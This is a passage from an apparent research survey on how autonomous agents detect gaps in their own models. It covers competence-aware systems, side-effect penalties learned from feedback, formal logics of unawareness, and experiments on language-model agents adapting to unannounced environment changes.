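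Suppose instead that ambulances are equally likely in every state the car represents. Every state is then a blind spot, and the features don't help the car choose when to ask. If it asks in 14 percent of situations, it will on average ask in 14 percent of those with an ambulance and drive on in the other 86 percent. It would have to ask every time to avoid all the errors.

The cleaning robot could face either case. If the owners laid limestone on ten of the forty squares, the robot could learn from a few labels to ask on those ten. If it worked in two corridors with the same layout, one ceramic and one limestone, and could not tell them apart, it would need to ask every night.

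An accurate map of an agent's blind spots shows where the agent should not trust its own choice, but it does not give the agent the missing feature. Someone still has to find out why the choice can't be trusted there.

### Inconsistent approvals as evidence of a missing feature

A *competence-aware system* learns from a person's responses how much help it needs. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system with four levels of autonomy: a person performs the action, approves it beforehand, supervises it and can override it, or is not involved. The system learns to predict the person's responses and chooses the level with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of the person's help. In a simulation of campus deliveries, a robot came close to the best choice of level after about 275 responses when it repeated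 one delivery, and about 375 when the deliveries varied.

Basich and colleagues also describe how a missing feature disrupts this process. Suppose a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and has no feature that distinguishes them. If a person correctly approves push doors and refuses pull doors, the answers look random to the robot.

In a follow-up, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, use this apparent randomness to find the feature:

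1. The robot looks for a state and action that it has met many times, 30 in the experiments, without being able to predict the person's response confidently. The method assumes that people are consistent apart from a little noise, so such a state suggests a missing feature.
2. It searches the features that its sensors deliver but its model does not use. It selects the one that correlates most strongly with the responses, called the *discriminator*.
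3. It trains a new predictor that includes the discriminator on three quarters of the recorded responses, and tests it on the rest.
4. It adds the discriminator to its model if accuracy improves by a set margin and no other state becomes unpredictable.

For example, the person may approve half of the robot's attempts to open closed doors and refuse the rest. When the robot separates the doors by size, it finds that the person approved all the light ones and refused all the heavy ones. The expert in Innes and Lascarides's work names the missing variable when asked, but here the robot has to find it from approvals and refusals alone.

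Basich and colleagues tested the method on campus deliveries. The robot began with two features of obstacles, the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open. The simulated person also considered the visibility at crosswalks, the size of doors and whether they opened by pushing or pulling. To make the search harder, the researchers added misleading features, such as door colours that matched door sizes perfectly in one building, and made 5 percent of the simulated person's responses random.

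When deliveries varied, the robot found the missing features and eventually chose the best level of autonomy in nearly every state. A robot that could not add features improved by only a few percentage points. When the robot repeated a single delivery, it never learned that visibility mattered, because it used only one crosswalk, where visibility never changed.

The cleaning robot also repeats a single job. If the whole corridor is limestone and the cleaner objects to every scrub, her responses are consistent, so they don't prompt the robot to search for a missing feature. The robot would learn not to scrub there, which protects the floor, but it would have no basis for treating a ceramic corridor differently.

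Basich and colleagues prove that no unpredictable states remain in the long run if the robot and the person share the same finite set of possible features, the person is consistent, and every situation recurs often enough. The robot cannot add a feature that none of its sensors detect, because that feature is outside its set. It may add a correlated feature instead, but this can cause errors where the correlation fails. For example, if the green doors in one building happen to be lightweight, a robot could learn to open green doors and then try to open a heavy one elsewhere.

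If no substitute exists, the robot can still respond sensibly to answers it cannot explain by continuing to ask for approval. Whether it does depends on the penalties its designers set, because it always chooses the level with the lowest penalty. If the penalty is high for asking for approval and low for an override, the robot may act under supervision and rely on the person to stop it in time.

### Learning a penalty for side effects

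In the delivery experiments, the person mostly judges whether the robot can perform an action. A negative side effect occurs when the robot completes its task but harms something else. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) studies a robot that pushes a box to its destination as fast as possible and dirties a rug on the way. Some other methods have the agent ask permission before changing features it already represents, but this robot starts with no information about the harm.

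The robot learns a penalty function from feedback and then plans with two objectives in strict order, first the task and then the penalty. The user sets a *slack*, the amount of task performance the robot may give up to reduce harm. To find the smallest slack that avoids all harm, the robot removes every harmful action from its model and plans again. If the shortest route takes 20 steps and the shortest one that avoids the rug takes 23, the slack must be at least 3 steps.

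Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several types of feedback on 15-by-15 grids, with a penalty of 10 for a severe side effect and 5 for a mild one:

| Type of feedback | Result when side effects were avoidable |
|---|---|
| Exact penalties for randomly chosen actions | Large reduction in harm after 500 queries |
| Strict approval, which rejects every harmful action | Large reduction in harm after 500 queries |
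| Lenient approval, which rejects only severe harm | Mild side effects remained |
| Corrections while the robot works | Large reduction with few samples, but someone must watch constantly |
| Demonstrations | Harm did not always fall, even with more demonstrations |

In these tests, the robot represented the type of surface under the box. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed that feature, because the task did not need it, the robot became worse at avoiding harm. This can happen even if every label is correct. Suppose a fifth of the labelled pushes were on the rug, with a penalty of 10 each, and the rest had no penalty. A robot that represents only whether it is pushing the box learns the average penalty of 2 per push.

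| Route | Pushes | Pushes on the rug | True penalty | Penalty the robot predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 10 | 4 | 40 | 20 |
| Around the rug | 14 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

Because the harmless route is longer, the robot predicts that it does more damage. More labels would make its estimate of the average more precise but would not change its choice.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also propose *environment shaping* as a way around the missing feature. A person changes the room, for example by laying a protective sheet over the rug, instead of teaching the robot about the rug. In one box-pushing test, a simulated designer needed to see at most five of the robot's routes to find a change that prevented the side effects. Five hundred pieces of feedback did not prevent them, partly because the robot lacked the relevant features and partly because it was not allowed to take a longer route.

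In the corridor, the building manager could switch to a neutral detergent. The robot would keep scrubbing as before, with no feature for stone, but the etching would stop. An outside observer can therefore prevent a harm without giving the agent the missing feature, but the observer must know about the harm. The simulated designer had a list of 24 possible changes and could calculate the penalty for each.

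### Inferring what another agent cannot see

An observer can use an agent's behaviour to work out which features it lacks, instead of labelling actions for it to learn from. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) separates mistakes due to missing features from carelessness and other random errors. The distinction matters because missing features call for a new sensor or a better label, while random errors call for training or reminders.

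The observer knows the true state at every step, all the features that matter and the best policy. It considers each set of features, b, that the actor might be unable to see, and each possible rate of random error, η. After watching the actor take actions a₁, a₂ and so on, it calculates

```
P(b, η | data) ∝ P(b) × P(η) × Πᵢ Σₛ P(s | oᵢ) × π(aᵢ | s, η)
```

Here oᵢ is what remains of the true state at step i after removing the features in b, and s is the state the actor may believe it is in. The last factor is the probability of the actor's action if it takes the best action in s, except for a share η of actions that it chooses at random.

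In one test, an agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not see colour. Suppose it has four moves, only one of which is best for each colour, and an observer sees it step towards a red object. If the agent can see colour and acts at random 10 percent of the time, the probability of that step is 0.1/4 = 0.025. If it cannot see colour and assumes that everything is green, the probability is 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925, or 37 times as high. If it acts at random 40 percent of the time, the second probability is only 7 times as high as the first. An observer who underestimates how often the agent acts at random will therefore mistake random moves for evidence of a missing feature.

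After 100 observations, the method gave a 70 percent probability to the correct answer, that the agent lacked only colour. It was less accurate about random error, estimating 40 percent when the true rate was 10 percent.

In a second test, people cooked dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where they could not tell the salt from the sugar. About 24 percent of their actions were errors, and fewer than a third of those errors came from confusing salt and sugar. The method identified the exact pair of ingredients about 30 percent of the time. Guessing would succeed 0.2 percent of the time, since there are 470 ways to choose up to three of the 14 ingredients.

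A building manager could apply the same reasoning to the cleaning robot. The robot scrubs ceramic and limestone the same way, so it probably has no feature for floor type. But the manager can conclude this only if floor type is already on the list of features to consider. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the observer's list is complete, so their method identifies features that the agent lacks and the observer has, but cannot reveal any that both lack.

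### The limits of observers

People have blind spots too, so Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, pair an agent with a fallible person. In their example, the agent has trained among large trucks but never encountered an ambulance, while the person recognises ambulances but is uncomfortable driving among trucks. The method uses the person's demonstrations to find features that the person relies on and the agent ignores. When such a feature is present and the two would act differently, the method marks a probable blind spot in the agent. To find the person's blind spots, it uses the simulator to identify situations where the person's likely action would be much worse than the agent's. Whichever of the two seems safer then takes control.

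Relying on outside observers works only if at least one of them uses every feature that matters for safety. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also assume that the agent's sensors pick up something that correlates with its blind spots. If neither the robot nor the cleaner knows that acid damages limestone, both will treat scrubbing as acceptable, so no disagreement will reveal the problem. More observers help only if they miss different things. Two people who each overlook 20 percent of harms will together overlook 4 percent if their mistakes are independent, but 20 percent if they had the same training and overlook the same harms.

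Fatigue can make labels wrong as well as fewer. When a person corrects an agent as it works, the agent takes silence as approval, so it labels every harm the person overlooks as "good". If the oracle in the ambulance example catches only half of the errors, it must give 1,197 labels instead of 598 for a 95 percent chance that at least one is "bad". The number of questions is also a burden. A cleaning robot that asked for help on 14 percent of its forty squares would ask about 2,000 questions a year. Competence-aware systems reduce this burden by learning when help is unnecessary, but they learn it from the same human responses.

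Some harms are hard to judge one action at a time. When an agent cleans a stone surface, for example, each scrub removes a tiny amount of stone, and an observer might reasonably approve every one. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (2023), Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues instead had the agent learn from labels on whole runs. In one task, a car causes a mild side effect if it drives fast through puddles for more than a quarter of its route. The agent learns a small model that tracks what has happened during the run and predicts how severe the side effect will be at the end. With 75 labelled runs for box pushing and 300 for driving, these models were right for about 90 percent of new runs.

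When the agent could give up 20 percent of its task performance, it avoided all such side effects in 10,000 simulated runs of each task. The earlier method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, which scores single actions, caused severe side effects in at least 95 percent of runs. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of judging whole runs, because the earlier method did just as badly here on harms caused by single actions. It divides the allowed performance loss among individual steps, which left too little for any one precaution that lowers performance a lot, such as wrapping the box. Srivastava and colleagues also give the agent a list of relevant facts to track, including puddles and pedestrians, so a designer has already supplied the features.

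An observer can label a whole run only after the harm is done, and may take many runs to notice gradual damage. Suppose each nightly scrub removes 0.25 percent of the floor's original shine, and the cleaner notices when 10 percent is gone. She will report the damage after 40 nights, slightly later than the statistical test that needed 35 slow runs. Someone who knows that acid etches limestone could stop the robot before its first scrub, so an observer's knowledge can help more than long observation.

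Large language models were probably trained on many warnings about acid and limestone, so a model could provide this knowledge without a person watching. HUME and SCOPE already query pretrained models, but nothing would prompt them to query about the stone while the cleaning was going well.

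## Whether an agent can know that it is unaware of something

An agent that knew its model was missing something would have a reason to ask questions even while its work was going well. The cleaning robot has no concept of etching, but it could reason that its designers are unlikely to have thought of everything. Economists and logicians have studied this kind of reasoning since the 1980s, mostly with people in mind. Their best-known result, a theorem from 1998, seems to show that standard models of knowledge rule out unawareness. The replies to it show that an agent can know, without contradiction, that it is unaware of something. It is harder to establish whether that knowledge helps the agent avoid harm.

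### Uncertainty, probability zero and unawareness

Unawareness, the lack of a concept, differs from uncertainty, but a person can have both at once. *Information Structures with Unawareness* (Li, 2008) gives the example of Charlie, who sometimes loses his hearing and then cannot tell whether it is raining outside. It has never occurred to him that he might have a hearing problem. During an episode, he is uncertain about the rain and unaware of his hearing problem.

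Being unaware of an event is also different from giving it a probability of zero. Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, shows how a person's choices can reveal the difference. Suppose someone is buying a firm that may face a lawsuit, and can choose between three contracts that are otherwise the same:

| Contract | Who pays for a lawsuit | Extra payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer | None |
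| 2 | The seller | None |
| 3 | The seller | The buyer pays the seller more if there is no lawsuit |

A buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but prefers both to contract 3. A buyer who is certain there will be one is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 but prefers both to contract 1. A buyer who is unaware that lawsuits are possible can be indifferent between all three, which neither belief allows. The test works only if the buyer can read the contracts without starting to think about lawsuits. Schipper notes that choices reveal much less about unawareness if the options can change what a person is aware of. A similar test on a language model would have this problem, because any question about etching introduces the idea.

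An agent can also be aware of something and confidently wrong about it. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, describes an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable when it is losing money and committing fraud. The investor is plainly thinking about the firm's profits, yet he meets the definition of unawareness that some economists use, because he does not know that the firm is profitable (it isn't) and does not know that he does not know. He may instead be unaware of a sophisticated type of fraud that his checks could not have ruled out.

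### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) starts from the model of knowledge that economists normally use. In this model, Ω is the set of possible states of the world, and an *event* is a set of those states. For example, "the floor is etched" is the set of states in which the floor is etched. Two operators describe the agent. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has happened, and U(E) is the set of states in which it is unaware of E. The symbol ¬ means "not", so ¬K(E) is the set of states in which the agent does not know E.

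The theorem uses three axioms about unawareness:

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)) | An agent that is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that it does not know |
| KU introspection | K(U(E)) = ∅ | An agent never knows of a specific event that it is unaware of that event |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | An agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it |

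Suppose a man is having a house built, and it has not occurred to him that city regulations might forbid the driveway he has planned. He does not know that they forbid it, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know, which supports plausibility. To know that he was unaware of the regulations, he would have to be thinking about them, and so would be aware of them, which supports KU introspection. AU introspection extends the same idea, because even considering whether he is unaware of the regulations would bring them to mind.

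Two common assumptions about knowledge complete the theorem. *Necessitation*, K(Ω) = Ω, means that the agent always knows tautologies, which are true in every state. *Monotonicity* means that if E implies F, an agent that knows E also knows F. The proof is short:

```
U(E) ⊆ U(U(E))           by AU introspection
     ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E)))      by plausibility, applied to U(E)
     = ¬K(Ω)             by KU introspection
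```

For the cleaning robot, with E as "the floor is etched", the steps are:

1. If the robot is unaware of E, it is also unaware of the event "the robot is unaware of E".
2. It therefore does not know that it does not know this event.
3. By KU introspection, the robot does not know this event in any state. "The robot does not know that it is unaware of E" is therefore true in every state, which makes it a tautology.
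4. A robot that is unaware of E therefore fails to know a tautology.

Under necessitation, an agent always knows the tautology Ω, so it is never unaware of anything. Under monotonicity, an agent that knows any event also knows Ω, because every event implies Ω. An agent that is unaware of even one event does not know Ω, so it knows nothing. Neither result fits the cleaning robot, which knows its position and battery charge but has no concept of etching.

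Dropping both assumptions does not fix the standard model. Dekel and colleagues argue that an agent that is aware of a statement should at least know obvious tautologies about it, such as that the statement implies itself. Under this weaker assumption, an agent that is unaware of even one statement is unaware of every statement and knows nothing.

"Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness" (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) traces the problem to the use of the same states as both the modeller's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If a robot has no concept of etching, the states it considers should leave etching out, but the modeller's states have to include it.

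### States in more than one vocabulary

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) separates these two jobs with a *lattice* of state spaces, an ordered collection in which some spaces describe the world in a richer vocabulary than others. Each state in a richer space has a matching state in every poorer space that gives the same description with some facts left out.

Two spaces are enough for the corridor. The rich space has four states, which record whether the floor is clean and whether it is etched. The poor space has only the states "clean" and "dirty". Suppose the robot always detects dirt correctly but reasons in the poor space:

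| True state | What the robot considers possible |
|---|---|
| Clean and intact | Clean |
| Clean and etched | Clean |
| Dirty and intact | Dirty |
| Dirty and etched | Dirty |

The robot knows an event if the event holds in every state the robot considers possible. When the floor is clean and etched, the robot knows that the floor is clean. It does not know that the floor is etched, that the floor is intact, or even that the floor is one or the other, because the poor state "clean" leaves etching out.

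In this model, the event "etched" holds in two of the rich states, and its negation, "intact", holds in the other two. Neither holds in the poor states. This cannot happen in a standard model, where every event is either true or false in every state. It blocks step 3 of the proof. "The robot does not know that it is unaware of etching" is true in all four rich states but has no meaning in the poor ones, so it is not true in all six states. The robot can fail to know it and still know everything that is true in all six. The three axioms hold in lattice models, as do necessitation and monotonicity.

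The lattice gives a consistent description of an agent that is unaware of something but knows other things, though only someone with the rich vocabulary can write that description. In the poor space nothing appears to be missing, so this version of the model does not explain how the robot could suspect a gap.

### Objections to the theorem's assumptions

Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that unawareness violates necessitation, so nobody can use necessitation to rule it out. The proof assumes that necessitation fails whenever an agent lacks some knowledge without knowing that it lacks it. An example from Dekel and colleagues shows that this assumption is wrong. In the example, a dog barks if a human intruder enters, and a cat howls if a dog enters. Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson interprets either noise correctly, but when he hears nothing, he still considers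 a human intruder, a dog and no intruder all possible. In the silence, he does not know that there is a human intruder. He also does not know that he lacks this knowledge, because he still considers it possible that a human intruder has entered, in which case he would know it. Necessitation still holds, because he knows every tautology.

*Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2024) presents a later version. In any state where the agent has this kind of unawareness, it considers no states possible and, by definition, knows nothing. This removes the contradiction, but only by accepting the theorem's conclusion from monotonicity. The model therefore cannot represent a robot that knows where it is and is unaware of etching.

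Fritz and Lederman (2015) raise a stronger objection in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*. The theorem requires the axioms to hold in every state of the model, but the arguments for them cover only *real* states, the ones that represent situations the modeller wants to describe. A model can also contain states whose only purpose is to represent what the agent cannot rule out. For example, suppose an economist studies rational traders who suspect one another of being irrational. The model needs states in which traders are irrational, even though the economist does not predict that they will be.

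Some of these extra states have to violate KU introspection. By step 2 of the proof, an agent that is unaware of E does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of E. A modeller normally represents an agent's not knowing a statement by including a state in which the statement is false. Here, that is a state in which the agent knows that it is unaware of E.

Fritz and Lederman give a model with four states, of which only state 1 needs to be real. In the table, {2} means the event "the true state is 2", and so on.

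| True state | States the agent considers possible | Unaware of {2}? | Unaware of {3}? | Unaware of {4}? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

In state 1, all three axioms hold and the agent knows tautologies, yet it is still unaware of some events. The axioms fail in the other states. In state 3, for instance, the agent knows that it is in state 3, so it knows that it is unaware of {2}.

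In state 1, the agent knows that it is unaware of something, because every row of the table contains a yes, but there is no particular event that it knows it is unaware of, because every column contains a no. Events not listed in the table either match one of the three columns or are events that the agent is aware of in every state.

This reply has a drawback, which Fritz and Lederman show with a theorem of their own. The theorem assumes that an agent aware of an event's negation is aware of the event, and that an agent aware of "E and F" is aware of both E and F. Under these assumptions, an agent in a standard model that is aware of one event is aware of all events, because standard models treat logically equivalent statements as the same event. E is equivalent to "E and a tautology", so an agent aware of E is aware of the tautology, and therefore of its negation, a contradiction. The contradiction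 is equivalent to "the contradiction and F" for any F, so the agent is also aware of F.

They respond by rejecting the assumption about "and" for some kinds of awareness. A person can understand "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" without having the concept of a black hole, but a standard model treats this contradiction and the same one about black holes as a single event. Rejecting the assumption is reasonable if the objects of awareness are events. For an agent that stores sentences or predicates, the assumption is more natural, and a lattice is the better model.

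### Knowing that something is missing without knowing what

KU introspection rules out knowing of a particular event that one is unaware of it. It does not rule out knowing that there is such an event. The difference is in the order of the symbols, where ∃x means "there is an x":

```
∃x K(U(x))   There is a particular x that the agent knows it is unaware of.
K(∃x U(x))   The agent knows that there is something it is unaware of.
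```

Dekel and colleagues reject only the first of these, and write that an agent may well know that it is unaware of some event. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2006) presents a logic that can express the difference. In one example, a family doctor sends a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of things that could help the patient, but is unlikely to know what they are.

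Under the usual assumptions about knowledge, no agent in this logic could be unsure whether it was aware of everything. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) corrected this by giving each possible world its own vocabulary. The cleaning robot can then consider two worlds possible, one with exactly its own vocabulary and one with extra terms. If it does not know which world it is in, it is unsure whether its model is missing anything.

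Schipper (2022), in *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*, similarly extends the lattice model so that an agent can refer to statements it does not yet understand. In his example, a German hears an Inuit speaker mention "muruaneq", a kind of soft deep snow. The German cannot tell when the statement would be true, but must realise that it is about something. An agent in this model can satisfy KU and AU introspection while knowing that there might be something it is unaware of.

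These models show that an agent can consistently believe it is unaware of something, but the agent also needs a reason to believe this. Schipper cites Grant and Quiggin's argument that people should infer their own unawareness from their past experience and from the unawareness they see in others. A robot whose engineers had to add a variable in each of the past eight years could draw the same inference, though it could be wrong. In the models in Walker's *Unawareness with “Possible” Possible Worlds* (2011), an agent can have a false belief about whether it is fully aware.

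A planning agent can easily justify the general claim that its model is missing something, because every planning model leaves features out, mostly on purpose. But the agent needs the narrower claim that its model is missing something relevant to what it is about to do.

### What the general knowledge can guide

The clearest use of knowing that one is unaware of something is to keep options open. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics*, a 2014 survey, calls this a preference for flexibility and reports that it grows as decision makers become more unaware of states that affect their outcomes.

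Suppose a planning agent orders the detergent for the corridor. It can buy a fixed two-year supply for $900 or pay $500 a year for a plan it can cancel. If an unforeseen problem makes the detergent unusable after one year, a replacement for the second year costs $500. Let p be the probability of such a problem.

```
expected cost of the fixed supply = 900 + 500p
expected cost of the yearly plan  = 1,000
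```

The yearly plan is cheaper when p is above 0.2. The agent can estimate p from how often similar products have had to be replaced, without any idea what the next problem will be. But the choice protects only the budget, because under either plan the robot etches the floor until someone discovers the problem.

General knowledge can also justify a search, such as trying the explore action that Halpern, Rong and Saxena studied, or asking someone. The doctor's knowledge is useful because the doctor also knows when to ask and whom. A robot could have a rule to ask the building manager, before its first run in each new building, whether its method might cause a problem. It needs no concept of stone to ask, but it gets a useful answer only if the manager knows about acid and limestone.

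A robot that knows only that it is unaware of something cannot use that knowledge to decide which action to avoid. In the logic of Halpern and Rêgo, the concepts an agent lacks are only labels, and swapping two of them does not change what the agent knows. If the robot has the same reasons for suspecting an unknown harm from detergent as from plain water, it has to treat both suspicions alike.

Suppose the robot subtracts the same expected cost for unknown harm from every way of cleaning, and nothing for staying at its dock:

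| Action | Value of the task | After subtracting 4 | After subtracting 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub with detergent | 10 | 6 | −2 |
| Scrub with plain water | 7 | 3 | −5 |
| Stay at the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single penalty makes the robot switch to water. With a penalty of 4, it scrubs with detergent as before, and with a penalty of 12, it stops cleaning both ceramic and limestone.

Partial information can break the tie, and Halpern and Rêgo allow agents to have some information about things they are unaware of. If the records contain more surprises caused by chemicals than by water, the robot might subtract 6 for detergent and 2 for water. Water then scores 5 and detergent 4, so the robot chooses water even though it has no concept of etching. This requires the robot to represent whether an action uses a chemical, and that feature must be related to past harms. Halpern and Rêgo also say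 that people who gather enough partial information about something eventually name it and add it to their language.

### What would settle the disagreement

The replies to the 1998 theorem leave little doubt that an agent can consistently know that its model is missing something. The open question is whether an agent is more confident of this where its model is actually missing something harmful.

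Suppose a robot works in 100 buildings, and its model omits a harmful feature of 30 of them. If it reports a 30 percent chance of a harmful gap in every building, its estimates are correct on average but give its owners no reason to inspect one building before another. If it reports 60 percent in 40 buildings and 10 percent in the other 60, and both figures are accurate, inspecting the 40 buildings would find 24 of the 30 gaps. When the harm leaves no trace in the robot's record, the robot would need other information to distinguish the buildings in this way, such as what kinds of floor older buildings tend to have.

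The answer also depends on what kind of unawareness the agent has. Fritz and Lederman distinguish failing to attend to something from lacking the concepts to think of it. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory knows that a dog did nothing in the night, but does not attend to this until Holmes mentions it. A doctor in the 1940s, by contrast, lacked the concept of AIDS. In Li's version of the story, asking Watson whether there could have been an intruder is enough for him to work out that there was none, because he already knows that the dog did not bark.

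A robot controlled by a large language model may be more like Gregory than like the doctor, since the model was probably trained on text about acid and limestone. Researchers could test this by giving such robots tasks with hidden harms and asking them either nothing, a general question about what the planning model might be missing, or a specific question about the harm. If the robots identified the harm nearly as often after the general question as after the specific one, knowing only that something is missing would be useful, because a robot could ask itself the general question. If only the specific question worked, someone else would still have to supply the missing feature. The test would also need harmless tasks, because a robot that warned of twenty possible harms on every floor still couldn't tell which floor to avoid.

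## How often untracked changes leave usable evidence

A robot can detect a gap in its model from its own record only if the missing feature leaves a trace there and the robot uses that trace. The proof that some changes are undetectable therefore matters much more if most harmful changes leave no trace than if most leave a strong one. Experiments from 2021 to 2026 show that agents often fail to use strong traces. But these experiments are poor evidence of how common traces are, because most of the researchers chose changes that were bound to disrupt the agent's task.

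### Reasons to expect a trace, and reasons not to

An untracked change is likely to leave traces, mainly because physical properties affect one another, as gravity affects the pole in CartPole. Designers leave hundreds of properties out of most machines' representations, and these properties affect speed, energy use or whether an action succeeds.

However, designers do not choose what to leave out at random. *NovelGym* gives the example of the height of a lamp, which is a new concept for an automated vacuum cleaner but irrelevant to its cleaning. Testing tends to expose the omissions that do disturb the task. Suppose a first model omits 50 features that strongly disturb the task and 50 that barely disturb it. If testing exposes 45 of the strong ones and 5 of the weak ones, and the designers add those to the model, 45 of the 50 remaining omissions are weak.

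This argument has a gap, because testing can expose a feature only if the feature varies during the tests. The cleaning robot's designers tested it on ceramic tiles, so the model could omit floor material even if a change in material had a large effect. But the robot may scrub a damaged floor as easily as an intact one, in which case its designers have no practical reason to represent the damage.

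Engineers also remove traces on purpose. Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, describe an underwater vehicle whose planning software came from a simulator, where every change in perception reflected a real change in the world. In the open sea, noisy sensors would make such a system report discrepancies constantly, and it could get stuck replanning and drift off course. The developers therefore used bounding boxes to simplify the sensor data before it reached the planner. The vehicle needed this step to work, but simplifying the data also hides any real change smaller than the detail removed.

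### Prediction errors without a loss of performance

A change can make an agent's predictions less accurate without hurting its performance. Boult and colleagues measured both effects in CartPole, using an agent that never updates its model. At each step, the agent simulates a push in each direction and chooses the one that should bring the pole closer to upright. The researchers gave it wrong values for features it cannot observe, and recorded how far its predictions were from the next observation and how well it kept the pole up.

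| What differs from the agent's model | Prediction error | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the agent's push | Grows with the difference | Barely changes, except at the extremes |
| Gravity or pole length | Above zero | Barely changes, except at the extremes |
| A steady sideways force on the cart | Grows with the difference | Falls as the difference grows |
| A second cart that the agent cannot observe and that never affects the first | Zero | No change |

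An agent that misjudges the strength of its push still knows which way to push, but an agent that ignores a sideways force makes worse choices, because the force can change which direction is best. If the change is extreme enough, no choice helps. For example, if the sideways force is stronger than the agent's push, the pole falls whatever the agent does.

These results support the view that traces are common, since an agent that checks its predictions could detect changes that an agent watching only its score would miss. Detecting the traces can also take few steps. By the simulator's equations, a push of normal strength changes the cart's speed by 0.195 metres per second in one step when the pole is upright, and a push 10 percent stronger changes it by 0.215. The simulation has no noise, so one step is enough to reveal the difference. If measurements of a real cart's changes in speed had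 noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, the test used for the corridor would need about 225 steps, or 4.5 seconds at 50 steps per second.

Other changes leave much fainter traces, partly because the agent is good at its task. Gravity turns the pole only when the pole leans, so an agent that keeps the pole nearly upright also keeps the trace of a gravity change small. At a lean of 1 degree, doubling gravity changes the pole's rotation speed by an extra 0.3 degrees per second in each step, while a 10 percent stronger push changes it by an extra 1.7. The small effect may be why HYDRA, the model-repairing agent, made no repairs when Mohan and colleagues roughly doubled gravity.

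### Strong evidence that agents fail to use

Singh and colleagues studied what happens when a trace is strong, using a program called AGNI to change the environment of command-line agents. OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 does most of the work:

1. It attempts a task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. It lists the assumptions behind its attempts, such as that a certain command works in the usual way.
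3. It proposes changes that break one of these assumptions. A change can affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is allowed to do, or how the environment responds.
4. It builds the changed environment and writes a new reference solution. AGNI keeps the change only if the new solution passes the task's tests and the old one fails.
5. It attempts the changed task eight times. AGNI requires at least one success, and every success must show that the agent adapted to the change.

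Singh and colleagues then gave seven models the original and changed versions of tasks from three collections, without mentioning the changes. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after each change.

| Model | Endless Terminals (140 tasks) | TB-Lite (118 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2 (87 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
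| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Models that did better on the original tasks did not always adapt better. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 before the changes and 13 points lower after.

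In another test on the same collection, the models received instructions that described what had changed but not how to respond. They regained 72 percent of their lost performance on average, with a range from 59 to 82 percent. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing about the change in advance, and the rest from the difficulty of working around it.

GPT-5.5 also acted as a judge and labelled how far each run on Endless Terminals got in dealing with the change:

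| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was unexpected | 80.6 percent | 80.0 percent |
| Identified the cause | 78.5 percent | 55.3 percent |
| Found an approach that worked | 77.5 percent | 47.1 percent |

The two models detected the changes equally often, but Grok-4.20 identified the cause much less often. It repeated a failed approach in 41 percent of runs, compared with 10 percent for GPT-5.5. The labels may favour GPT-5.5 because it also created the tasks and judged the runs, but the gap is large.

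In one task, the agent had to count the log entries that contained words such as ERROR. In the changed version, the logs used a different text encoding, so an ordinary search found nothing. One GPT-5.5 run treated the zero counts as suspicious, but it searched again in the same way and reported that the words did not appear. A run by the weaker GPT-5.4-mini had access to the same evidence, and it inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and counted correctly.

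Some evidence appears only if the agent looks for it. In another task, the agent had to build a login service, and the change made the finished program fail when it started. One GPT-5.5 run checked only that the program file existed, which gives the same result whether or not the program works. Another run launched the program, read the error message and fixed the problem.

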